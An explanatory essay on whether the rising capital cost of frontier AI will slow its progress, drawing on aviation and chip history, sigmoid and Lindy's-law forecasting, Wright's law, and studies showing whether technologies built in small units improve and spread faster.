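# Does the cost of frontier AI make its progress more like aerospace or like microelectronics?

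## What is being compared, and what would count as a stall?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google spend heavily on the large buildings, specialized chips and electricity needed to make them. People disagree about whether that expense will slow progress, and both sides argue from the history of other technologies. Aircraft speed, nuclear power and spaceflight advanced quickly for a few decades and then slowed, while computer chips improved for half a century. One explanation is that every new aircraft, reactor or rocket requires a huge investment before anyone learns whether it works, whereas chips come in small, cheap units. If that explanation is right, whether AI progress slows could depend heavily on which group AI belongs to.

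A model is a program whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train a model, a developer runs it on large amounts of text and other data and adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. Developers make many trial runs before the final training run, which produces the version they release. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request or carry out a task. Compute means the computing operations used in training, testing or inference, and also the capacity to perform them. A developer pays for training once per model, however many people use it, but inference costs grow with every request.

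### Where the comparison comes from

In *Web Design* (September 2014), a talk to designers posted on the site Idle Words, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski compared computing with aviation. Airliners of the 1920s flew at 170 kilometers an hour, the DC-3 of the 1930s at 333, the Stratocruiser of the 1940s at 480 and the Boeing 707 of the 1950s at nearly 1,000. A Boeing engineer in 1965 had good reason to expect routine supersonic travel within fifty years, but the most advanced airliner of 2014, the Boeing 787, flies slower than the 707. Cegłowski attributed this to diminishing returns, unwanted side effects such as the sonic boom, and existing planes being good enough.

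Cegłowski thought computing had reached the same point. Around 2005 Intel was working on a processor with a clock speed (the rate at which a chip steps through its operations) of 7 gigahertz, but found that it gave off 150 watts of heat and changed its plans. Phones and laptops were already good enough for most of what people did with them, so he predicted that the internet of 2060 would look recognizably like that of 2014. He used cost only as a supporting point, noting that faster planes cost more to design and operate and that Intel had to build a new factory every two years. He hardly mentioned AI except to ridicule it. The part of the talk that has aged badly is his choice of a simulated worm with 302 neurons as the state of the art in simulating intelligence.

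Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, applied the airspeed curve to AI in June 2024 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They were arguing against the belief that models would keep gaining new abilities as developers made them bigger, through many more tenfold increases in scale. Clock speeds and airplane speeds had both risen for decades and then stopped rather suddenly, without warning in either trendline. Chipmakers had decided that more clock speed was too costly and mostly pointless. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that language models might have a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left or none at all, and that developers would stop scaling as a business decision. This was more an argument for uncertainty than a forecast of a plateau. Later that year, after news reports that several leading developers were having trouble with their next models,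 Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor wrote in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that it was premature to declare scaling dead.

Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) challenges the cruder version of the argument. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that starts out exponential, growing by a constant percentage, and then flattens. Alexander grants that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid. The airspeed record is an example. Three or four generations of engine each improved, hit a limit and gave way to the next, until the record stuck at about 3,500 kilometers an hour. But nobody can tell from this when a given curve will flatten. For years, official forecasters have predicted that solar power would level off the following year, and it has kept growing.

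Alexander's main example is a paper on AI itself. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR had found that the horizon at 50% success had doubled every seven months since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to the fifteen leading models in the same data and estimated that the inflection point, where growth begins to slow, had passed on June 6, 2025. The next model released landed above their curve. Alexander is a little hard on them, since they disclaimed any rigorous forecast and held that data alone cannot rule out either an exponential or a sigmoid. But their method did favor the answer they got. They minimized errors in hours, whereas METR had used logarithms,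 so the few most recent models, which had by far the longest horizons, largely determined the fit.

Inspecting the curve won't settle the matter, because a sigmoid's early growth reveals little about its ceiling. The standard sigmoid has the form L/(1 + e^(−k(t − m))), where L is the ceiling, k the initial growth rate and m the midpoint. Well before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than the 1, so the formula is nearly L·e^(−km)·e^(kt), a plain exponential. The ceiling and the midpoint then enter only through the product L·e^(−km), so a low ceiling reached soon fits the early data about as well as a high ceiling reached much later. Three perfect measurements would in principle fix all three parameters, as *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* points out, but a little noise in them leads to very different estimates of the ceiling.

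For anyone who can't model the process behind a trend, Alexander falls back on Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. He dates the present era of AI from 2019, which gives seven more years, with a 22% chance that the trend ends within two. (Under this rule, a seven-year-old trend has a probability of 7/(7 + s) of lasting another s years, which is 7/9, or 78%, for two years.) The rule is weak. In 1965, aircraft had been getting faster for about sixty years, so the rule would have given even odds of sixty more, but ordinary airliners had already reached the speed at which they still fly. One miss doesn't refute a probabilistic forecast, but it is a reason to prefer Alexander's other advice, which is to understand the process that produces the trend.

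Heavy investment is one candidate for such a process, and some forecasters already apply this idea to AI. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that funding will not sustain the present growth of training compute beyond about 2029 unless AI is a transformative commercial success by then. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects also take longer to get from an investment decision to a working installation.

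### What "capital intensive" can mean

A commentary in Fortune (2025) called AI development "enormously capital intensive", citing clusters of chips that cost billions of dollars and single training runs that can cost tens of millions. The clusters cost roughly a hundred times as much as the runs, so an argument about capital can go wrong if it confuses the two.

Capital intensity, fixed cost and unit size are different quantities. Capital intensity is the amount of long-lived investment in plant, machines and buildings per unit of output. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics instead divides capital by hours of labor, which measures something closer to mechanization. Fixed cost, which includes the cost of the factory, is what a producer must spend before selling the first unit, regardless of how many it sells later. Unit size is the cost of one new attempt, that is, of the smallest complete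 thing someone can build and try, such as one reactor or one chip.

A chip plant can require a huge investment even when the investment per chip is tiny. Texas Instruments' *Sherman, Texas* describes a potential investment of $40 billion in up to four connected plants, which are planned to make hundreds of millions of chips a day. The plan is plausible, since Texas Instruments' *Richardson, Texas* reports that the company's two plants there already make 100 million a day. If the Sherman plants cost the full $40 billion and made 200 million chips a day for ten years, they would produce 730 billion chips, with an investment of between five and six cents per chip.

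Chipmaking is capital intensive relative to sales, even though the capital in a simple chip comes to pennies. TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the advanced processors in AI servers, reported capital spending of $15.7 billion on revenue of $40.2 billion for a single quarter in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). That is 39 cents per dollar of sales, up from about 30 cents over the past three years, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. The ratio somewhat overstates the burden, because much of the money goes into plants that will serve later years' sales.

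The money and time an attempt takes depend on who is making it. TSMC needs five to seven years to develop a new manufacturing process, equip it and bring it to high volume. A customer with a new chip design needs far less money and time, because it pays TSMC to make the chip in a plant that many customers share. TSMC also reuses some equipment from one generation to the next, and is converting machines from its 5-nanometer process to make 3-nanometer chips.

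In AI, the data center is the plant, a training run is an attempt, and an answer to a user is a unit of output. A data center can host many training runs, as well as inference, so its price is not the price of an attempt.

### Stalls in performance, in cost and in use

A stall is a lasting fall in the rate at which a particular measure improves, so whether a technology has stalled depends on the measure. Clock speed, one measure of best performance, stopped climbing around 2005, but the number of transistors on a chip kept growing. Computing also spread further than ever as buyers moved to laptops and then phones, which had less memory and weaker processors than the desktops they replaced. The cost of a given level of performance is separate from both best performance and use, since a technology can stop getting better and still get cheaper for decades.

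The same distinctions are easy to lose in AI. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) covers a long-running Stanford study under two headlines, that scaling is nearing its limits and that AI "is not yet paying its way". The first is a claim about performance and the second about commercial return, and either could be true without the other. Narayanan and colleagues argue that products lag well behind what models can do and that adoption lags further behind the products. If so, use of existing models could keep growing for years after capabilities stopped improving.

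Even "best performance" can be measured in ways that give very different results. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google found for AI on real work inside the two companies. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the benchmark trend implied. Benchmarks and real work could therefore support opposite conclusions about whether progress has stalled, even if the data on both are good.

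A stall can also be a slowdown rather than a plateau. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute improves performance by the same amount. If compute growth slows from tenfold every two years to tenfold every four, performance keeps rising, but at half the rate.

### Wright's law

For cost there is a standard yardstick, and it comes, as it happens, from aviation. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) credits it to a 1936 study of airplane production by Wright, who noticed that unit cost falls as a power of cumulative production:

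C(n) = C(1)·n^(−b)

Here C(1) is the cost of the first unit, C(n) is the cost of the n-th, and b is a constant that differs between technologies. *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) gives the law in this form. Some writers use the average unit cost instead of C(n), as *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) does when it applies the law to the magnets and lasers of future fusion plants. Doubling n multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), whatever the starting n. The fraction saved at each doubling, 1 − 2^(−b), is the learning rate.

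If b = 0.322, the learning rate is 20%. When the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64, the eighth about $51, the hundredth about $23 and the millionth about $1.17. A reactor builder and a chipmaker could therefore have the same learning rate but see very different total cost reductions, because the reactor builder makes far fewer units.

The law also ties cost to use. If a factory's output stays flat, each doubling of the cumulative total takes twice as long as the one before, and the yearly fall in cost shrinks toward zero. A stall in use can therefore cause a stall in cost, even without a technical obstacle.

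Whether production causes the savings is less clear. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested forecasts from the law on 51 products and technologies and found that they worked reasonably well. But cumulative production of many products grows at a fairly steady rate, and if that rate is r, Wright's law predicts that the logarithm of cost falls by b·r every year. The same pattern would appear if costs simply fell over time, regardless of production. Lafond and colleagues note that causation may also run the other way, since a lower price brings more buyers. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) sensibly uses "experience curve" for the plotted data, whatever their shape, and "Wright's law" for the hypothesis that they follow a power law. Both terms describe cost rather than best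 performance, so a 707 could become cheaper along such a curve without becoming any faster.

### The hypothesis and what would count against it

In testable form, the capital explanation is that a technology's improvement slows sooner and more sharply the larger its unit size is relative to what its funders can pay. Unit size here means the cost of one attempt at improvement, not the cost of a factory. The claim would be false if it were about factories, because chips kept improving while their factories grew more expensive.

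The hypothesis predicts that technologies with large units have lower learning rates or stall earlier. If a broad comparison found no such pattern, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. A single exception would be weaker evidence. For example, processor clock speeds stalled because of heat, even though chips are small and cheap. This shows only that a technology can stall for reasons other than capital.

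Timing gives a sharper test. If costly attempts cause the slowdown, it should come after attempts have become costly, and improvement should pick up again when someone makes them cheaper. The test should also consider whether progress would have stalled anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the end of rising airplane speeds mainly to a market that preferred fuel efficiency. If they are right, airlines would have declined to fly faster even if prototypes had been free, and airplane speed, the most famous curve in this debate, does not support the hypothesis. A defender of the hypothesis must also define an attempt before looking at the record. Otherwise, they can always fit the definition to the result by counting factories where progress slowed and chips where it didn't.

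If the hypothesis is right, the best frontier AI performance will improve more slowly as training runs and the data centers behind them come to cost more than companies can raise. Meanwhile, the cost of matching existing performance may keep falling, and use may keep spreading. Several years of steady frontier progress on flat spending would count against the hypothesis, and so would a slowdown while money was still plentiful and attempts were still cheap enough to repeat.

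## Why might large fixed costs slow a technology down?

A large unit size could slow a technology in several ways, most simply because the same money buys fewer attempts. Suppose two industries each spend $100 billion and have a learning rate of 20%, but one makes units that start at $5 billion each and the other makes units that start at $1,000. If each industry paid the starting price throughout, the first would get 20 units and the second 100 million. Twenty units is about 4.3 doublings, so under Wright's law the last one would cost 0.8^4.3, or 38%, of the first, which is $1.9 billion. A hundred million units is about 26.6 doublings, so the cost would fall to about 0.3% of the starting price, or $2.66.

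The gap would remain even if the two industries' learning rates differed greatly. The makers of the $5 billion unit would need a learning rate of 75% to cut their cost to 0.3% of its initial level, while the other industry would reach 38% with a learning rate of only 3.6%.

Still, the $2.66 should not be taken literally, partly because the example holds prices constant while costs fall. If each unit instead sold at its new, lower cost, the same money would buy 49 of the large units or about 350 billion of the small ones. That is more than forty small units for every person on Earth, so the second industry would probably run out of customers before all the money was spent.

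The learning rate is also a guess for any new technology. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) uses rates of 15%, 20% and 25% for electrolyzers, which split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Small differences in the rate compound much more over 26 doublings than over four. The paper also separates the cost of the electrolyzer from the costs of the surrounding plant and construction, which may fall more slowly. In the example, if a tenth of the original cost never fell, the $1,000 unit would still cost just over $100 at the end, and the advantage of small units would shrink from more than a hundredfold to about fourfold.

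| Assumption (20% learning rate unless stated) | Final cost of the $5 billion unit, as a share of the first | Final cost of the $1,000 unit, as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|
| Constant prices | 38% | 0.27% |
| Falling prices | 29% | 0.02% |
| Constant prices, 15% learning rate | 50% | 1.3% |
| Constant prices, 25% learning rate | 29% | 0.05% |
| Constant prices, a tenth of the cost never falls | 44% | 10% |

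The example is too favorable to large units because it assumes they cost what their builders expect. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, compared the final costs of 11,011 projects with the estimates at the time of the investment decision. Nuclear plants overran by 120% on average, aerospace projects by 60% and solar farms by 1%. If units budgeted at $5 billion overran by 120%, $100 billion would pay for nine of them instead of twenty.

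### Delay, caution and old equipment

Each attempt can benefit from the last only if they come one after another, so twenty plants begun in the same year will share the same mistakes. If a plant takes ten years to design, build and run for long enough to judge, an industry gets four generations in forty years, however much it spends. Tobias Schmidt, who studies energy technology, described the problem to David Roberts in *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?* An engineer who improves a huge plant has to wait for the next one to use the improvement, and for the one after that to try again if it disappoints. On a production line, engineers can try a change, see the result and try again. Even there, most units are copies of the one before, so making 100 million units involves fewer than 100 million attempts.

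Companies also tend to be more cautious when each attempt is expensive. Suppose a company has $10 billion and a type of experiment that works one time in five. At $5 billion per attempt, it can try twice, with a 64% chance that both attempts fail and ruin the company. At $10 million per attempt, it can try fifty times, almost certainly succeed at least once, and have $9.5 billion left. A company facing the higher price will sensibly stay close to the last design that worked, and so learn less from each attempt.

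Where a failure can also kill people, regulators want evidence of safety before a new design enters service. Gathering it can take years, and engineers then hesitate to change a part that has already passed. Some of this caution comes from physics. *Physical Limits to Modularity* (Whitney, 2005) notes that a jet engine's rotor will explode unless engineers balance it to within a hundredth of a percent. It adds that no amount of testing can rule out every dangerous side effect in a mechanical system, so there is always a case for another test. Safety requirements can also make a design more complex and harder to build. *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects on power generation technology* (Pratama, Gidden and colleagues, 2025) partly attributes the rising cost of nuclear plants to this added complexity.

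Few companies can afford a $5 billion attempt, which limits the variety of ideas tried. *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) places energy technologies on a scale from lumpy (large, expensive, indivisible units) to granular (small, cheap units that scale by repetition). It argues that granular technologies let newcomers enter and challenge established firms, because each investment is small.

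But more competitors can also mean less learning for each of them. If four companies divide the twenty large units equally and share nothing, each makes five, and cost falls to only 60% of the first unit's instead of 38%. Atouife and Jenkins raise the same possibility for electrolyzers, where two designs made in both China and the West could follow four separate learning curves. Dividing the 100 million small units the same way raises their final cost from 0.27% to 0.42% of the first unit's, which hardly matters. Only an industry with small units can therefore try many designs and still build each one often enough to get most of the savings from learning.

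Existing equipment can also slow a technology down, because its owners have already paid for it. Suppose an old power plant costs $30 per megawatt-hour to run, and a better design would cost $25 to run plus $20 to repay its construction. The new design may well be cheaper than the old one was when new, but the owner compares $30 with $45 and keeps the old plant. The makers of the new design lose an order from which they would have learned. This delay is longer for expensive equipment, which tends to last longer. Across the energy technologies that Wilson and colleagues studied, unit cost statistically accounts for 80% of the variation in technical lifetime. In a market that isn't growing, buyers replace one unit in forty each year if units last 40 years, and one in four if they last four years. Small units can also be subject to lock-in. Wilson and colleagues give the example of railway gauges,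 a standard that is hard to change because it involves many interdependent parts.

### When attempts get more expensive

If each attempt costs more than the last, steady progress may require budgets to grow, possibly faster than revenue. Suppose an industry spends 10% of its revenue on new attempts, and that this spending doubles every year while revenue grows by 30%. The share of revenue spent on attempts rises by a factor of 2/1.3, or about 1.54, each year, and passes 100% during the sixth year. Investors, lenders and governments can cover the difference for some time, as they may for AI, but eventually spending can grow no faster than the income that supports it.

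Progress need not stop when revenue limits spending. If each doubling of spending brings the same gain, cutting spending growth to 30% a year leaves progress at a little over a third of its earlier pace. Revenue also depends on progress. Improvements raise the limit on spending if they attract many new buyers, but not if buyers already find the product good enough.

Unlike the others, this mechanism can affect an industry whose attempts are cheap, because many small experiments can add up to a research budget that outgrows sales. Conversely, an industry that earns $500 billion a year can afford a $5 billion attempt.

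### What large units have in their favor

Geometry is one good reason engineers build large machines. The amount of metal in a spherical tank grows with its surface area, but its capacity grows with its volume, so its cost rises roughly as the two-thirds power of its capacity. A tank with twice the capacity costs about 1.59 (2^(2/3)) times as much, which lowers the cost per liter by 21%. This is nearly the same saving as a doubling of production brings at a 20% learning rate.

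Pratama and colleagues illustrate how this affects the argument for small units with a hypothetical technology that starts at $100 per kilowatt and saves as much from doubling the size of a unit as from doubling the number of units. One developer builds a thousand 1-megawatt units and gets the cost down to $6 per kilowatt. Another goes straight to 125-megawatt units, which cost $14 per kilowatt, and also reaches $6 after building eight of them. The final costs match because each developer goes through about ten doublings. The first doubles only the number of units, while the second doubles their size about seven times and their number three times.

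So fewer attempts don't have to mean a higher final cost. Dahlgren, Göçmen and colleagues argue in *Small Modular Infrastructure* (2013) that mass-producing small units generally saves about as much as building larger ones. They still favor small units, because the main operating advantage of large ones is that they need less labor, and cheap automation can remove that advantage. In American coal power, though, larger plants explain almost three quarters of the fall in cost between 1908 and 1970, according to Wilson and colleagues.

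The savings from size run out sooner, however. Materials, transport and demand limit how large a single machine can usefully get, and a builder who approaches those limits too quickly may lose the expected savings. Pratama and colleagues estimate that coal plants had a 39% cost penalty because their size grew faster than their builders' experience. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, an advocacy group, makes a similar complaint about American and European reactors in *Right Sizing Reactors* (2026). But it also notes that South Korea and China reduced the cost of large reactors by standardizing them and building them in series, so size alone did not prevent savings.

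A high fixed cost can even help when sales are growing, because a company can spread the cost of research over more units. If developing one generation of a product costs $10 billion and the company sells a billion units, research adds $10 to the cost of each. If the next generation costs $15 billion to develop and sales double, research adds $7.50. A company with sales that large can afford research that no small rival could. The fixed cost becomes a burden when development costs keep rising after sales stop growing.

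States can go further because they can fund a project for decades and survive its failure. Wilson and colleagues observe that high upfront costs and the serious consequences of failure strengthen the case for governments to guarantee returns or share the risk. Such support weakens several of the mechanisms above, especially caution, but it does not necessarily lower costs. Nuclear power had a negative learning rate, meaning that its costs rose with experience, yet it still spread where governments backed it strongly. A technology's use can therefore grow even as its costs rise, as long as someone is willing to pay.

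### Complexity as a rival explanation

Large machines are often complicated, and complexity could slow their improvement even if money were unlimited, so capital may not be the problem at all. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) gives a simple mathematical model of how this might happen.

In the model, a technology consists of n components, each with its own cost. Changing one component affects a cluster of d components, namely itself and d − 1 others. An attempt at improvement has four steps:

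1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the cluster that depends on it.
3. Draw a new random cost for every component in the cluster.
4. Keep the change if the cluster's total cost has fallen, and otherwise discard it.

If a single component's cost c starts at 1, and each attempt draws a new cost at random, spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that an attempt beats the current cost is c. A successful attempt halves the cost on average. The cost therefore falls by about c²/2 per attempt, and so declines in proportion to 1/t over t attempts. Progress slows because successful attempts become rarer as the cost falls.

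Clusters make success much rarer. When a single component has reached a tenth of its maximum cost, one trial in ten improves it. With three linked components, each at a tenth of the maximum, the three new costs must add up to less than 0.3, and the chance of that is 0.3³/6, or about one in 220. For a general cluster the rate of improvement becomes

dc/dt ≈ −K·c^(γd+1)

where K is a constant and γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of an individual component. After many attempts, cost falls as t^(−1/(γd)). This is Wright's law with b = 1/(γd), if cumulative production stands in for attempts. When γd is 1, each doubling of attempts halves the cost. When γd is 3, a doubling saves about 21%, close to the 20% in the worked example, and when γd is 10 it saves only 7%.

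The exponent does not depend on n, the number of components. More components delay the start of steady improvement but do not change its eventual pace, which depends on how tightly they interact. When some components have more connections than others, the one that is hardest to improve determines the pace. For each component, McNerney and colleagues find the size of the smallest cluster through which a trial can change it. The largest of these sizes replaces d in the exponent. If a single component is much harder to improve than the rest, cost falls in steps separated by long flat periods, so a long pause does not necessarily mean that the technology has reached its limit.

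McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that real engineers don't search at random and can redesign a machine so that fewer of its parts interact. The model also lets an inventor discard a failure without consequence, whereas a company that builds a bad power plant may have to live with it for decades. The model is most useful here because it leaves out money, which separates the effect of unit size from that of complexity. Unit size determines how many attempts a budget buys, and complexity determines how much each doubling of attempts lowers the cost. If γd doubled in the worked example, the exponent would halve, and each final cost, as a fraction of the initial cost, would become its square root. The large unit would end at 62% of its initial cost instead of 38%, and the small one at 5% instead of 0.3%.

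If expensive technologies improve slowly, complexity could therefore be the cause. Wilson and colleagues found that unit cost statistically accounts for 77% of the variation in the number of parts in energy-using technologies. But the number of parts is the wrong measure of complexity in the model, as Whitney's comparison of chips with aircraft shows. About 300 people can design a microprocessor with 3 million parts and bring it to full production in three years, which is 900 person-years of work. An airplane with 3 million parts may need 5,000 people for five years, or 25,000 person-years.

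Whitney's explanation is that chips process information, whereas aircraft process power. A chip designer can combine standard components from a library because a circuit that treats anything up to half a volt as zero tolerates considerable interference. In a jet engine, vibration and heat can carry about as much power as the engine usefully delivers, and weight limits force single parts to do several jobs. Schmidt suggests asking what else must change when one part does. A phone still works with a bigger battery of the same voltage, but longer blades may cause a wind turbine to fall apart.

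Schmidt distinguishes complexity in a product from complexity in the process that makes it. A stone axe takes perhaps five steps to make, and even automation would improve little. A solar panel is a simple object, but making one takes hundreds of steps, and engineers can make each step cheaper. In *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (2020), he and Abhishek Malhotra add another obstacle to learning, the need to adapt a technology to each site. A builder who has to redesign a plant for every location repeats less of the previous job, whatever the plant costs.

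*Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) provides some direct evidence that interactions between a technology's parts affect how fast it improves. The study took the 100 most-cited patents in each of 27 technologies and counted six words, such as "prevent" and "overcome", that tend to signal conflicts between parts. Aircraft patents had the most. Technologies with fewer of these words tended to improve faster, but the correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, which leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) identifies another cause of different improvement rates, which is that performance depends more strongly on a machine's dimensions in some technologies than in others. Word counts are a crude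 measure of interactions, and the test did not control for unit cost, so it supports complexity as a cause of slow improvement but doesn't rule out capital.

Expensive projects with simple designs and cheap products with tightly connected parts could help show whether high costs or complexity and customization slow a technology down. In data from Flyvbjerg and colleagues, solar farms, which can be very expensive but consist of identical panels, almost never overran their budgets by much. IT projects need little heavy equipment, yet they overran by 73% on average, more than aerospace projects did. This hints that complexity or customization is responsible, although a cost overrun is not the same as slow improvement. Their headline comparison, a 12% average overrun for modular projects and 54% for all others, is much weaker evidence, because they classified as modular the four types of project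 with the smallest overruns.

Capital and complexity may also be hard to separate because complexity affects how much an attempt costs. According to Whitney, a component on a chip behaves the same way in the finished system as it does alone, so engineers can learn a lot by testing it separately. A mechanical part behaves differently once it is connected to others, so the only conclusive test may be to build and pay for the whole machine.

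## Do technologies built in small units improve faster?

On average they do, but unit size accounts for only a fifth to a third of the differences in how fast technologies improve. The three most relevant comparisons, all published since 2020, come from climate research, where people want to know which clean technologies could become cheap and widespread soon enough to matter.

Wilson and colleagues plotted several measures of progress for energy technologies, from household appliances to power plants, against the size or cost of a single unit. *Evaluating the Role of Unit Size in Learning-by-Doing of Energy Technologies* (Sweerts, Detz and van der Zwaan, 2020) collected published learning rates and estimated a typical unit size in megawatts for each technology. *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries* (Greene, Gidden and colleagues, 2026) went beyond energy to industrial, agricultural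 and digital technologies, and measured how quickly each one spread.

| Study | Measure compared with unit size or cost | Cases | Share of variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | Learning rate per doubling of total capacity | about 31 technologies | 33% |
| Wilson and colleagues | Learning rate per doubling of the number of units | about 15 technologies | 33% |
| Wilson and colleagues | Years taken to go from 1% to 50% of the market | about 35 technologies | 22% |
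| Sweerts and colleagues | Learning rate per doubling of total capacity | 41 technologies | 22% |
| Greene and colleagues | Speed of spread within a country | 1,169 national histories of 79 technologies | at most 32%, even with other characteristics added |

The case counts for Wilson and colleagues are calculated from their correlations and p-values. A p-value is the probability of seeing a correlation at least this strong if no real one exists, and it depends only on the correlation and the number of cases. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the correlation in the first row (p = 0.0007), but it is harder to rule out for the second (p = 0.025).

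### Learning rates

Small units get more doublings of production from the same budget, and these studies ask whether each doubling also saves more.

Technologies built in smaller units improved faster in the data of Sweerts and colleagues. The learning rate, which is the percentage by which cost falls each time total capacity doubles, was 1.5 percentage points lower for every tenfold increase in unit size. On their fitted line, technologies with units under 10 kilowatts have learning rates above 17%, and those with units over 100 megawatts have rates below 11%. If total capacity grew from 1 megawatt to 1 million megawatts, a technology with an 11% learning rate would end up four times as expensive as one that started at the same cost and had a 17% rate.

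Learning rates for individual technologies scatter widely around that line, from −2% for pumped hydroelectric storage to 39% for central air conditioners. Judging by the published confidence interval, the standard deviation of the 41 rates is about ten percentage points. Knowing a technology's unit size would reduce the typical error in guessing its learning rate from ten points to eight or nine. If the scatter is roughly bell-shaped, a technology with 1-kilowatt units has a higher learning rate than one with 1-gigawatt units about three times in four.

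The sample also mixes different kinds of product. The 18 technologies that use energy, such as appliances and vehicles, have an average learning rate of 20%, compared with 14% for the 11 that store energy and 10% for the 12 that supply it. Eight of the ten technologies with rates above 20% are energy users, and the other two are lithium-ion batteries and solar panels. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect differences other than size between products such as air conditioners and power stations. Sweerts and colleagues raise this objection after fitting each category separately, and write that future research must resolve such issues before anyone can draw reliable conclusions. The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, was less cautious when it reproduced the result, writing in the caption to *Demand technologies show high learning rates* that learning from small-scale technologies "outperforms"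 learning from larger ones.

Comparing only technologies that do the same job partly avoids this problem. *The experience curve theory and its application in the field of electricity* (Samadi, 2018) reviewed 67 studies of electricity generation from 1997 to 2017. The costs of renewable technologies fell as capacity grew, and Samadi singles out small modular ones. But changing commodity prices and stricter safety rules also affected costs. The review probably adds less independent evidence than 67 new studies would, because Sweerts and colleagues also took their learning rates from the published literature.

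Published learning rates can also overstate how quickly large technologies improve. Wilson (2012), in *Up-scaling, formative phases, and learning in the historical diffusion of energy technologies*, pointed out that units grew as energy industries expanded. When builders double total capacity by making each plant twice as big, a standard learning curve counts the savings from size as learning. Wilson and colleagues calculated a second set of rates based on the number of units built instead of total capacity, and excluded the savings from size. These rates correlated just as strongly with unit size.

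This second result is fragile, though, because it rests on only about 15 technologies. The two lowest rates, both negative, are for nuclear power and for the equipment that removes sulfur from power-station exhaust. These two points could account for much of the slope.

### How quickly technologies spread

Greene and colleagues fitted sigmoids to national records of each technology's adoption and measured speed by the growth rate, k. A technology takes ln(81)/k years, or about 4.4/k, to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual ceiling. At the median k of 0.16, this takes 27.5 years.

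Smaller, cheaper and standardized technologies spread faster. Standardized technologies had a median k of 0.19, which implies that they take 23 years to spread, while those that builders must customize had a median k of 0.11, which implies 40 years. The differences between broad categories are larger, with medians of about 17 years for digital technologies and 55 for infrastructure.

There were two exceptions. The most expensive technologies spread somewhat faster than those just below them in price, and unit size made no detectable difference among technologies that mainly firms adopt. Small units may therefore spread quickly mostly because households can afford them. If so, the advantage should shrink when the buyers are companies with large budgets, and it would be weak evidence about whether engineers learn faster from small units.

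Cheap technologies can also spread slowly. In the data of Wilson and colleagues, the slowest to spread was the car, which needed new roads and changes in how people organized daily life. Newer technologies have also tended to spread faster. Greene and colleagues found that the median time from 10% to 90% fell from 44 years for the oldest technology in their data, commercialized in 1743, to about seven for the newest, from 2011. Their data cover only technologies that reached the market, so they can't show how many cheap ones failed before then.

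### Forecasts that ignore unit size

A technology's own history may be a better guide than the size of its units. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the costs of 53 technologies with a model that contains nothing about how anyone builds them:

log C(t) = log C(t−1) + μ + n(t)

C(t) is the cost in year t, μ is the technology's average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock. A shock in one year carries over into all later years, so forecasts further into the future are less certain. Farmer and Lafond picked past dates, forecast later costs using only data from before each date, and checked the errors. Trends sometimes broke, but the breaks were too small and rare to make forecasting useless.

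The uncertainty is still large. If the shocks have standard deviation K and the forecaster estimates μ from m yearly changes, a forecast τ years ahead has an error variance of K²(τ + τ²/m). The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. Suppose the logarithm of cost has fallen by 0.10 a year for 20 years, with K = 0.15. The forecast cost in ten years is 37% of today's, with about a one-in-three chance that the true figure will be below 21% or above 66%.

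The costs of different technologies have changed at very different rates. The cost of a watt of solar capacity fell from $1,910 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, in 2013 dollars. Nuclear electricity in the United States became two or three times as expensive over roughly the same period, and the price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years. Solar and nuclear fit the unit-size explanation well, but the model can forecast their costs without using unit size or any other explanation. Unit size is more useful for technologies too new to have a record, which are the ones Sweerts and colleagues had in mind.

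Patents offer another way to estimate how fast a technology improves when there is no long record of its performance. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, sorted 97% of US patents into 1,757 technologies and calculated how central each technology's patents were in the citation network. A patent is central if many chains of citations run through it. Earlier work on 30 technologies with measured performance had found that centrality was by far the best patent-based predictor of yearly improvement. Singh and colleagues used that relationship to estimate rates for all the others.

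Their estimates of annual improvement range from 1.9% for mechanical devices that remove hair and wrinkles to 228.8% for the management of computer networks. Most of the fastest technologies are software, which fits the unit-size explanation because software costs almost nothing to copy. The slowest technology counts against that explanation, since hair removers are among the smallest and cheapest machines. Our World in Data likewise lists bicycles and refrigerators, along with coal plants, among technologies that do not follow Wright's law.

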